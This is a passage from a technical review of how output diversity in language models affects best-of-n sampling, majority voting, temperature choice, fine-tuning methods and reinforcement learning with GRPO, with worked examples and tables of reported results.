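So far, p and the scores have been specific to one task. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that a pretrained model needs coverage to do well under best-of-n on tasks its developers may not have chosen yet. They use "coverage" in a different sense from the share of problems solved.

The *coverage profile* compares the model with a reference that produces good answers, such as an expert. Each of the expert's answers has a ratio, which is the probability that the expert gives it divided by the probability that the model gives it. The coverage profile at N is the share of the expert's answers whose ratio is N or more. Despite the name, a low value is good, because it means that few of the expert's answers are at least N times less likely to come from the model. For example, if an expert writes a certain proof half the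 time and the model writes it 1% of the time, the ratio is 50, so the proof counts as covered at N = 100 but not at N = 10.

The theory also gives a sufficient number of samples. If the verifier is perfect and C, the coverage profile at M, is no more than a half, then best-of-n with at least 2M·ln(1/ε) samples has a success rate at most C + ε below the expert's. For example, if 5% of the expert's answers are at least 100 times less likely to come from the model than from the expert, then with ε = 0.01, about 920 samples bring the success rate within six percentage points of the expert's.

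Conversely, for any model and any expert, some task exists on which best-of-N falls short of the expert by at least half the coverage profile at 2N. Chen and colleagues therefore call good coverage both necessary and sufficient, but it is necessary only in this worst-case sense. For example, if an expert uses ten equally good proofs and a model always writes the first one, the model misses 90% of the expert's answers at every N. It still succeeds every time if the verifier accepts any valid proof, and fails only if the verifier requires one of the other nine. Diversity therefore helps when it isn't known in advance which answers will be accepted, but it may be unnecessary on a known task that accepts any correct answer.

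Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy loss on held-out text, the same logarithmic loss that SFT reduces. Even a perfect model would have some of this loss. The rest is the average logarithm of the ratio that defines coverage, with the source of the training data as the expert. The coverage profile measures how often that ratio is very large, so the average can improve while these rare, very large ratios become more common.

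Chen and colleagues produced this in a small transformer trained to find paths through graphs. In the fine-tuning data, 90% of the graphs required one rule and 10% required the opposite rule, but the model couldn't tell which rule a graph required. The loss fell throughout fine-tuning, but coverage improved at first and then deteriorated as the model increasingly favoured the common rule.

A simplified version with just two possible answers shows why:

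| Probability of following the common rule | Loss | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 82% | 95.7% |

The second model has less than half the loss and is much more accurate on a single attempt, but it is worse with eight attempts. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the lowest loss would therefore get the worse model for best-of-8.

A high loss also doesn't necessarily mean poor coverage. In a second experiment, the avoidable loss grew in proportion to the length of the path, while coverage stayed about the same. Chen and colleagues prove that next-token training can give a model good coverage even when its loss is large. To choose between checkpoints, they suggest a tournament. They compare each checkpoint with every other one, count the held-out answers to which the other gives at least N times as much probability, and pick the checkpoint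 whose highest count is lowest. On the graph task, checkpoints chosen this way did better at best-of-n than those chosen by loss.

### What an imperfect verifier changes

Outside formal proofs and a few similar domains, verifiers make mistakes, so high coverage may help little. Brown and colleagues found that going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of MATH from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, their selection methods, which used majority voting and a trained scoring model, raised accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

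Iyengar gives an exact formula for a verifier that accepts or rejects each sample, with the user receiving one of the accepted answers at random. Let t be the chance that it accepts a correct answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. It then accepts a sample with probability s = tp + f(1 − p), and the user receives a correct answer with probability

(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which doesn't depend on n. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as n grows. Drawing more samples therefore can't raise best-of-n accuracy above the first factor.

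If t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the three models from the beginning would score about 0.90, 0.69 and 0.50 with eight samples. Their order is unchanged, but the even model's lead over the all-or-nothing model shrinks from 50 points to 40.

The damage is greatest on hard problems, which are also where extra samples add the most coverage. With this verifier, the ceiling is 90% on a problem with p = 0.5, 50% at p = 0.1, and only 8% at p = 0.01. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes the related point that an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong if the verifier rejected many samples before it. If a verifier accepts every correct answer and one in a thousand wrong answers, fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong when it accepts one sample in ten, but about half are wrong when it accepts one in 500. When human experts rechecked accepted answers, the share that were wrong rose with the number of samples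 needed.

More variety can make this worse, because a varied model also produces more kinds of wrong answer. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, and the verifier accepts one in ten of the possible wrong answers. If the model has collapsed, it gives the same wrong answer every time, so the verifier has a 10% chance of accepting it, however many samples the user draws. If the model instead gives 20 independent wrong answers, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one is 88%, so the user is much less likely to find out that the model failed.

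That difference matters when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used HumanEval's standard tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. When they penalized wrong programs that passed the standard tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free, and could be zero for weak models and high penalties. Some weaker models also could not match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy, however many times they were resampled.

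On the same benchmark, Iyengar found that the tests caught a smaller share of the stronger model's mistakes. They accepted 31% of wrong programs from GPT-4o, but only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, an early open model. This is compatible with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, because that share also depends on how often the model is right. If the stronger model were right 90% of the time and the weaker one 10%, about 3% of the stronger model's passing programs would be wrong, against 12% of the weaker one's.

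When the user takes the answer that the verifier scores highest, the result depends on which answers get the very top scores. Suppose correct answers score about 0.8, and one sample in 200 is a polished wrong answer that scores 0.95. With four samples, the chance of selecting such an answer is 2%. With 500 samples, it is 92%. But if the highest-scoring answers are nearly always correct, more samples keep helping. Iyengar found both patterns with one combined scoring system. On MATH-500, its top-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, well above the roughly 81% from individual AI judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than using a single judge.

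Taking the majority view of several judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted as correct by at least six of eight AI judges, so nine judgements per answer gave essentially the same success rate as one. On GPQA, the judges' mistakes differed more, and nine judgements per answer raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 samples per question.

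## When does majority voting benefit from diversity?

In a majority vote, a correct answer wins only if it appears more often than any other answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave a model a few worked examples, sampled 40 solutions to each question, and took a majority vote on the final answers. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% with a single answer at temperature 0 to 74.4%.

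"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" hypothesizes that correct solutions, even when they take different routes, agree with each other on the final answer more often than incorrect solutions do. Majority voting depends on this assumption, which doesn't hold for every question.

### What the vote converges to

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives it, so voting ends up returning the model's most probable final answer. In their work on varied prompts, Wang, Chen and colleagues note that voting accuracy on a question tends to 100% only if the correct answer is the most probable one, while best-of-n with a perfect verifier tends to 100% if the correct answer has any nonzero probability.

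The table shows the chance that the vote is right for four imaginary models, with ties broken at random:

| Probabilities of the final answers | 1 vote | 5 votes | 25 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 40%, three errors at 20% each | 40% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
| Correct 40%, one error at 60% | 40% | 32% | 15% | 0% |
| Collapsed: correct 95%, one error at 5% | 95% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
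| Collapsed: correct 5%, one error at 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

The first two models have the same pass@1 and the same pass@5 (92%), so a perfect verifier would do equally well with either. They differ only in how their errors are distributed, yet majority voting improves the first model's accuracy and severely reduces the second's.

Majority voting barely changes the accuracy of a collapsed model. Suppose a model always gives one answer with 95% probability, and that answer is correct on 40% of a benchmark's problems. If the remaining 5% goes to the correct answer whenever the most likely answer is wrong, the model scores 41% with one sample and 40% with a majority vote over many samples.

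Real models fall between these extremes. *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, when prompted to reason step by step, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives the correct answer more often than any other answer on 88% of questions across six mathematics and science benchmarks, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct does so on 71%. Those figures are roughly the highest accuracy that voting can reach. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that, with nine samples per problem, a wrong answer outvoted the correct one on 28.4% of problems for GPT-4.1-mini.

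### Scattered errors and methods that meet

Variety among wrong answers helps majority voting because it splits the votes that don't go to the correct answer. Liu, Li and colleagues give an example from GSM8K in which the same model answers under two different prompts. With the first prompt, the model gives the correct answer 64% of the time and the two wrong answers 35% and 1% of the time. With the second, it gives the correct answer 60% of the time and each wrong answer 20% of the time. The first prompt is more accurate with one sample (64% against 60%) and with a majority vote over three samples (70.9% against 69.6%), but the second is more accurate with five (76.9% against 75.7%).

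*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that the number of votes needed grows as one over the square of the gap in probability between the correct answer and the most likely wrong one. A gap of 2 percentage points therefore requires about a hundred times as many votes as a gap of 20. This is also why voting accuracy can level off while coverage keeps rising, a pattern that *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) describes. The winning answer soon becomes clear on questions where it has a large lead, and after that extra samples mostly turn up correct answers that are too rare to win the vote.

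Majority voting benefits from a variety of methods when several of them lead to the same correct answer. Suppose a model's first token determines which method it uses. One method has a probability of 40% and leads to a wrong answer, while three others have 20% each and lead to the correct one. At temperature 0 the model always uses the first method and is always wrong. At temperature 1 the correct answer has a total probability of 60%, so voting finds it. If training then concentrates the probability on the most likely method, voting will fail too.

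Wang, Wei and colleagues found some evidence for this when they replaced sampling with beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial texts at each step and so produces similar solutions. On AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, the 20-billion-parameter model UL2 did better with a single beam-search solution (23.6%) than with a single sampled one (19.7%). With a majority vote over ten solutions, it did better with sampling (25.3%) than with beam search (21.2%). But UL2 scored close to chance on this test, and the two methods were about equal on a second benchmark.

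Diversity hurts majority voting when it makes the correct answer less common than a wrong one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 45% of samples and the most common wrong answer in 40%. Making the model more varied lowers the correct answer to 38% and adds new errors, but leaves that wrong answer at 40%. Pass@5 drops only from 95% to 91%, but the accuracy that majority voting approaches with more samples drops from 100% to 0%.

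Wang, Chen and colleagues found that varying the prompt raised the share of MATH problems that GPT-4o-mini solved at least once in 100 samples from 73% to as much as 79%, but did not consistently improve results under majority voting. The additional problems solved this way usually have only a few correct samples. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, for example, Qwen3-4B solved one competition problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. A verifier could pick out those two solutions, but they would lose a majority vote.

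A majority vote can be wrong because the correct answer got too few votes or because the model never sampled it. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separates these failures for three models, each answering 150 questions 16 times. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer appeared among the 16 samples in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the samples included the correct answer only 43% of the time. In the remaining cases, choosing better among the same samples wouldn't have helped.

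### The bias–diversity decomposition

*Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws* (Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) explains more formally why scattered errors help. It studies minimum Bayes risk decoding, which compares each candidate answer with a set of sampled answers and picks the candidate with the highest average similarity. This is the same as majority voting if similarity is 1 for matching final answers and 0 otherwise.

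Let u_ij be the score that candidate i gets from its comparison with sample j, let ū_i be the candidate's average score over all samples, and let û_i be the quality that a human judge would assign it. Then, averaging over candidates and samples,

mean (û_i − ū_i)² = mean (û_i − u_ij)² − mean (ū_i − u_ij)².

The left side is the error of the averaged scores. On the right, the first term, *bias*, measures how far the individual scores are from the human judgement. The second term, *diversity*, measures how much a candidate's scores vary from sample to sample. The formula subtracts diversity, so more diversity means less error if the bias stays the same.

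The first two models in the voting table show this exactly. Take four possible answers as the candidates, with a true quality of 1 for the correct one and 0 for the rest. (For the second model, two of the wrong answers get no votes.) With many samples, the terms are:

| Model | Bias | Diversity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 40%, three errors at 20% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Correct 40%, one error at 60% | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

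The formula doesn't imply that making a model more diverse will improve its majority vote. Kamigaito and colleagues prove that bias and diversity share a component, so it is hard to raise diversity without also raising bias. They also prove that diversity must approach zero as bias does, so a model whose samples are all correct loses nothing by lacking diversity.

A lower error also doesn't guarantee a correct vote. If a model gives the correct answer 34% of the time and three wrong answers 22% each, voting picks the correct answer with enough samples, and the error is 0.145. If it gives the correct answer 45% of the time, one wrong answer 50% and another 5%, the error is slightly lower, at 0.139, but voting picks the wrong answer with enough samples.

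Kamigaito and colleagues give a separate, information-theoretic argument for why more samples help. If the samples are independent once the correct answer is fixed, extra samples never reduce the information available about that answer, though each adds less than the one before. But this result assumes the best possible use of the samples, and majority voting may not achieve that. For example, when a model is wrong 60% of the time, each sample still adds information, but majority voting becomes less accurate as samples are added.

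Their experiments covered translation, summarization and image captioning, not reasoning. Less restricted sampling sometimes gave better results despite its higher bias, and they attribute the improvement to its greater diversity. But they used the same automatic metric to choose and grade the outputs, so the results are weak evidence of whether people would prefer those outputs.

### When more votes lower accuracy

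Since more votes help on some questions and hurt on others, a benchmark average can hide large changes in both directions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each of the 198 multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Accuracy, 1 vote | Accuracy, 64 votes | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
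| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

The averages rose because some questions gained a lot, a few of them more than 60 points. The last column overstates the harm because it counts every loss equally, even though a question that a model answers correctly 3% of the time can lose only three points.

Knowing in advance which questions to vote on would help. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that agreement among samples tracked accuracy closely on GSM8K but poorly on GPQA. Among the GPQA questions where Llama-3-8B's samples agreed most, the majority answer was right only 28.6% of the time, close to guessing among four options. Bahuguna voted only when a few initial samples disagreed and got almost the same accuracy as voting on every question. High agreement can mean that a model is right or that it keeps making the same mistake, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell which.

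Average accuracy can also rise at first and then fall. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works out when this happens for questions with two possible answers. If the model gives the correct answer with probability q, going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes its accuracy by

C(2n + 1, n + 1) × [q(1 − q)]^(n+1) × (2q − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The last factor is positive if q is above one half and negative if it is below, so each question moves in only one direction. The middle factor shrinks most slowly when q is close to one half, so those questions keep changing long after the others have settled.

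Suppose that q is 0.8 on half of a benchmark's questions and 0.45 on the other half. The first half improves quickly and the second half deteriorates slowly:

| Votes | 1 | 9 | 25 | 101 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 62.5% | 68.0% | 65.3% | 57.8% | 50% |

Liu cites Lingjiao Chen and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice physics questions rose and then fell as they added votes. Liu also proves that a test with few answers per question can't rule out such a reversal. With only five answers per question, researchers can estimate accuracy for up to five votes, but they can't determine it for a hundred without further assumptions.

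### How temperature moves voting accuracy

Temperature can change which final answer is most probable. If a model answers with a single token, raising the temperature brings the options' probabilities closer together but never changes their order. When the model reasons first, many different texts can lead to the same answer, so the order can change. In the example with four methods, the correct answer leads by 60% to 40% at temperature 1, but the wrong answer leads by 57% to 43% at temperature 0.5.

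*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of shift on GSM8K and MATH. As the temperature rose, single answers became less accurate, but voting over many samples became more accurate, often peaking near temperature 1. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower. Spreading probability more widely can make a better answer the most likely one, but it can also narrow the lead over other answers, so the vote needs more samples to select it reliably.

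Too much variety is still harmful. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, found that voting accuracy rises with temperature to a single peak and then falls. They tested 13 models on 200 MATH problems with 128 votes each. Compared with choosing the best temperature for each model, using one temperature for all of them cost, on average:

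| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost (percentage points) | 8.6 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 7.2 |

The best temperature also depended on training. Du and colleagues recommend 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models fine-tuned on the task. In their tests, models with lower token entropy did best at higher temperatures, with a correlation of −0.895 on MATH. Fine-tuning may leave a model with too little variety for voting, which a higher temperature makes up for. But the fine-tuned models were also better suited to the task, so they may instead have tolerated more randomness before their reasoning broke down.

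Li, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the temperature during sampling, lowering it when the top two answers were close and raising it when one was far ahead. With 40 samples, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH from 36.5% to 38.7%, averaged over ten starting temperatures. It beat the best fixed temperature by only 0.2 points, so most of the benefit came from correcting poor starting temperatures.

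## Do less diverse models gain less from extra samples?

Researchers can test this by drawing the same number of samples from two models that differ in diversity but are equally accurate on single answers. Such pairs are hard to produce because training that changes diversity usually changes accuracy too. Most of the relevant experiments aimed to build better models, not to isolate the effect of diversity. The most useful evidence comes from the several experiments that include pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy.

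### Averaging two checkpoints

Dang and colleagues wanted a model with the accuracy of a late SFT checkpoint and the variety of an early one. They used WiSE-FT, which averages the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of two versions of a model. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 to make fine-tuned models more reliable on unfamiliar data. If a weight is 0.2 in the early checkpoint and 0.6 in the late one, the averaged model uses 0.4. Running the averaged model takes no more compute than running either original.

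They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B on rephrased problems from GSM8K and MATH, and averaged the weights of the checkpoint from the end of the first epoch with those of later ones. They then sampled answers to MATH-500 problems and chose among them by majority vote or with an off-the-shelf scoring model. The averaged Gemma model did 5–7% better than the last ordinary checkpoint, and the gap grew with the number of samples.

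The averaged models' growing lead is what we would expect if diversity makes extra samples more useful, but these models also had a higher pass@1. New knowledge can also make a lead grow with the number of samples. Suppose two models are identical except that one solves a tenth of the problems 5% of the time and the other never solves them. The first model leads by half a percentage point with one sample and by eight points with 32.

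Another of their experiments comes closer to a fair comparison. They varied the early checkpoint's share of the weight average from 10% to 90%, and some mixtures beat the last checkpoint on pass@1 and the early checkpoint on pass@k. Since the early checkpoint has a lower pass@1 than the last one, some mixture between it and the best mixtures should match the last checkpoint's pass@1. That mixture's pass@k is probably still higher than the last checkpoint's, because the early checkpoint and the best mixtures both have a higher pass@k. Average accuracy would then not explain the difference in pass@k, though averaging the weights may change other things besides diversity.

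Raising the temperature was less effective, because it also made the answers less accurate. It increased the ordinary checkpoints' pass@k on GSM8K, but they did not match the final averaged model at any temperature up to 1.6.

Dang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek-R1's answers (the OpenThoughts-114k dataset). This training did less damage, but averaging the final checkpoint with the one from the third of five epochs still raised both pass@1 and pass@k on the 2024 AIME, a test with only 30 problems.

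Dang and colleagues also estimated how much repeated answers reduce the share of problems solved, without changing the model. They compared ordinary sampling with an ideal procedure that returns the k most probable *different* final answers. With two attempts, ordinary sampling solved 57% of GSM8K problems and the ideal procedure solved 76%. With four attempts, they solved 67% and 83%. Users can't run the ideal procedure directly, because they would need to know the probability of every final answer. Part of its advantage also comes from trying the most probable answer first, as a majority vote does. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that when only a few samples are drawn, many are wasted on repeats.

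### Limiting confidence during fine-tuning

Another approach is to prevent overconfidence by changing the fine-tuning loss. Feng Chen and colleagues, whom Dang and colleagues cite, did this in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning When Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025). They had also found that pass@k peaks early in fine-tuning, and they modified training to optimize best-of-n directly.

Ordinary SFT minimizes −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. For a user who will draw N samples and has a perfect verifier, the corresponding loss is the negative logarithm of pass@N:

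−ln(1 − (1 − p)^N).

Dividing the gradient of this loss by the gradient of the ordinary one shows how hard it pushes p upwards by comparison:

N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

| Current p | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.03 | about 0 |

With N = 8, a problem has almost no effect on training once the model solves it half the time, because eight attempts would then nearly always include a correct answer. With N = 64, this happens at 10%. Problems that the model rarely solves still have close to their full effect. The drawbacks are that developers must choose N in advance, and that training for 64 samples does little to make a single answer accurate. Because this loss gives up some single-answer accuracy by design, comparing it with ordinary SFT can't isolate the effect of diversity.

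In *LP-SFT*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tried to keep alternative tokens available without limiting the probability of the training example's own token. In one example, the starting model gives "divide", "let" and "we" a third of the probability each after the word "Now" in a worked solution, and the training text continues with "divide". Ordinary SFT raises the probability of "divide" without controlling how the rest is distributed, so "let" may lose almost all its probability while "we" keeps some. LP-SFT also penalizes changes in the ratios among the other likely tokens. "Divide" can still rise to 90%, but "let" and "we" should then keep about 5% each.

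They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on a mixture of mathematics, code and general instructions. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved with one sample and then with several:

| Model | MATH-500 (1 → 16) | AIME 2021–26 (1 → 32) | MBPP+ (1 → 10) | HumanEval+ (1 → 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.5 → 89.4 | 7.0 → 26.1 | 69.6 → 87.9 | 77.7 → 93.3 |
| Ordinary SFT | 51.6 → 85.8 | 4.6 → 21.7 | 57.1 → 81.5 | 58.3 → 88.5 |
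| LP-SFT | 64.2 → 89.2 | 6.8 → 27.8 | 69.2 → 85.7 | 74.7 → 90.3 |

LP-SFT did better than ordinary SFT in every cell, mainly because it did less damage to a model that was already good at these tasks. But it gained less from extra samples on every benchmark except AIME, partly because it started higher. As a share of the errors left after one attempt, the gains on MATH-500 were nearly equal (71% for ordinary SFT and 70% for LP-SFT). By that measure, ordinary SFT gained more on both programming tests, and LP-SFT gained more on AIME (23% to 18%). These results are a good argument for using LP-SFT, but they don't show that preserving alternatives makes extra samples more valuable.

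The same paper has a much better test of that claim, in a comparison between two of its baselines. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, using ordinary SFT and an existing variant called Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). DFT adjusts how strongly the model learns from each token according to the probability it already gives that token. To measure lost alternatives, they took tokens that the starting model had considered plausible, with a probability of at least 5%, and counted how many fell below 0.1% after fine-tuning. Ordinary SFT eliminated between 3.7% and 13.3% of them, depending on the model, and DFT eliminated about 70%. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

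| Loss | MATH-500 (1 → 16) | MBPP+ (1 → 10) | HumanEval+ (1 → 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 38.7 → 79.2 | 51.3 → 72.6 | 62.3 → 86.3 |
| DFT | 37.8 → 59.6 | 54.6 → 61.7 | 64.4 → 68.6 |

Both models were trained from the same starting model on the same data, and their single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 was within a point. With 16 samples, the DFT model was almost 20 points behind. On the programming tests, it was slightly better with one sample and much worse with ten. The DFT model had lost far more alternatives, and it gained far less from extra samples. Average accuracy can't explain these gaps, but DFT may have changed the model in other ways.

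However, preserving alternatives doesn't always help. On Llama-3.1-8B, LP-SFT scored lower than ordinary SFT on MATH-500, both with one sample (9.4% against 10.8%) and with sixteen (42.0% against 45.8%). Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger starting models have more reliable alternatives to preserve.

### Theorem proving

Formal proofs are a good test of the claim because a proof checker can identify valid proofs with almost no risk of error. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in the language Lean. They used several methods to train it further on about 10,000 theorems and tested each resulting model on 200 others.

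They argue that reinforcement learning loses diversity because of how it approaches its target, not because of the target itself. Suppose the starting model writes one valid proof 30% of the time, a second valid proof 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. An ideal target would remove the failures and keep the ratio between the valid proofs, giving 75% and 25%. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can reach the same accuracy by always writing the first proof. Their alternative has a setting, α, that controls how heavily training penalizes the model for dropping valid proofs. The penalty is heavy when α is near 0, and training behaves almost like ordinary reinforcement learning when α is near 1.

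To measure diversity, they calculated the entropy of the model's choice of tactics, which are the commands that break a proof goal into simpler ones. This is closer to variety of method than to variety of wording. Here are five of their 21 models, including two trained with the reinforcement learning algorithms ReMax and GRPO:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Tactic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 2.81 |
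| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 2.65 |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 2.04 |
| ReMax | 69.5% | 84.5% | 1.86 |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% | 1.64 |

The last three models are within half a point of each other on pass@1, and their pass@256 falls as their entropy falls. The highest and lowest pass@256 differ by five points, or ten theorems. The relationship isn't exact, since the model with α = 0.97 had about the same pass@1 as ReMax and slightly higher entropy, but its pass@256 was only 81.5%. The entropy also covers failed proofs, although models with equal accuracy fail equally often.

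The starting model caught up with GRPO at about 16 samples and was ahead after that. Kruszewski and colleagues found the reason by sorting the theorems by how often each model proved them. GRPO made many theorems of medium difficulty easy, but the trained model failed in all 256 attempts on several that the starting model had proved occasionally. With α = 0.25, this happened to only three theorems.

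A model can gain less from extra samples and still be more accurate. The α = 0.25 model gained 26.5 points, less than the starting model's 31.2, but it was more accurate with one sample and with 256.

### Gain and final level in Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues compared differ much more in training. Think and Instruct lost most of the pretrained model's diversity, while the RL-Zero models kept most of it. These are the results for 16 samples per problem:

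| Model | GSM8K: one answer | GSM8K: majority vote | GSM8K: at least one correct | Geometry: one answer | Geometry: majority vote | Geometry: at least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 56% | 80% | 95% | 21% | 25% | 50% |
| RL-Zero-General | 61% | 83% | 97% | 24% | 30% | 57% |
| Think | 93% | 93% | 94–97% | 51% | 55% | 60% |

On GSM8K, a perfect verifier would close the gap between the pretrained model and Think, but majority voting doesn't. The pretrained model gained 24 points from voting and was still 13 points behind Think. On the geometry problems from MATH, a perfect verifier choosing among 16 samples improved the pretrained model by 30 points and Think by only nine, but Think still finished ten points ahead.

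Think gains very little from voting on GSM8K because it has little room to improve. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the tiny gain to Think's nearly identical correct answers, which they say provide no independent signal. That can't be the main reason, because voting counts only final answers.

They also report that among models with equal accuracy in mathematics, those with more varied correct answers consistently gain more from sampling. Their main example is a pair of models that both solve about 49% of algebra problems. RL-Zero-Math gained 15 points from voting, while Think, with its reasoning suppressed, gained seven. But their full results also include pairs that point the other way. In this table, diversity is the average embedding distance between a model's 16 answers:

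| Task | More diverse model | Less diverse model | Diversity | One answer | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | RL-Zero-Math | Think, reasoning suppressed | 0.14 / 0.06 | 49% / 49% | 79% / 68% |
| Algebra | Instruct after SFT | Think after SFT, reasoning suppressed | 0.13 / 0.07 | 56% / 56% | 83% / 75% |
| Algebra | Pretrained | Instruct after DPO | 0.15 / 0.07 | 50% / 51% | 76% / 82% |
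| CRUXEval | Pretrained | Instruct | 0.24 / 0.06 | 16% / 18% | 61% / 76% |

The more diverse model covers more problems in the first two rows and fewer in the last two. Both supporting pairs include a Think model that has to answer without its usual reasoning. Such a model may fail on hard problems because it can't work through them, rather than because its attempts are too similar. On CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a short program will output, the result depends on how the user chooses an answer. Voting raised the pretrained model's accuracy from 16% to 36% and Instruct's only from 18% to 21%, although Instruct found the correct answer at least once on many more problems.

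The comparison between the two finished models is also mixed. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of tasks with one attempt and 95.7% with sixteen, while Instruct went from 81.2% to 98.2%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to extra samples from a collapsed model yielding identical solutions. But by their own embedding measure, Think's programs were slightly more varied than Instruct's (0.117 against 0.093). The same thing happened in geometry, where Instruct started eight points behind Think and finished almost four points ahead. On the instruction-following test IFEval, Think was again the more varied model, but there it overtook Instruct.

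Embedding distance is therefore a poor predictor of how much a model will gain. An embedding model may place a correct program very close to a nearly identical broken one, even though that small difference decides whether another attempt succeeds. These scores also leave out the reasoning, so they can't show whether Think tried different approaches before reaching its answers. Wang and colleagues counted the alternatives lost at each token, and Kruszewski and colleagues counted the tactics in a proof. Both measures track gains better than embedding distance does.

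### Many short attempts or one long one

Users can also spend extra computation on letting the model reason for longer before it gives a single answer. The Olmo 3 results allow a rough comparison, because Karouzos and colleagues tested Think both with its reasoning and without it:

| Task | One answer with reasoning | Vote over 16 without reasoning | At least one of 16 correct without reasoning |
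|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93% | 83% | 94% |
| Geometry | 51% | 26% | 39% |
| CRUXEval | 16% | 44% | 71% |

In geometry, one reasoned answer was better than sixteen immediate answers, even when a perfect verifier chose among the sixteen. On GSM8K, the immediate answers could match the reasoned answer only with a perfect verifier. On CRUXEval, a simple vote over immediate answers was far better than one reasoned answer.

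Think's low diversity probably doesn't fully explain the geometry result, since Think may be unable to solve some problems without intermediate steps. The comparison also doesn't control for compute, and Think wasn't trained to answer immediately. A fair test would give more and less diverse models the same number of tokens, to be used for either a few long attempts or many short ones.

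## Why would reinforcement learning depend on the diversity of its starting model?

A user with a good verifier can keep drawing samples until one is right. Reinforcement learning with GRPO needs both successful and failed rollouts for the same problem, because it learns by comparing them.

### One update with eight rollouts

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, and a checker gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one. If one attempt succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If six attempts succeed, each correct attempt gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. The update is proportional to the advantage, so rare successes and rare failures have the largest effects.

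When all eight attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, even if they fail in eight different ways or reach the correct answer by eight different methods.

### How often a group is mixed

Let p be the chance that one rollout succeeds and G the number of rollouts in a group. If the rollouts are independent, they all succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

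P(mixed group) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

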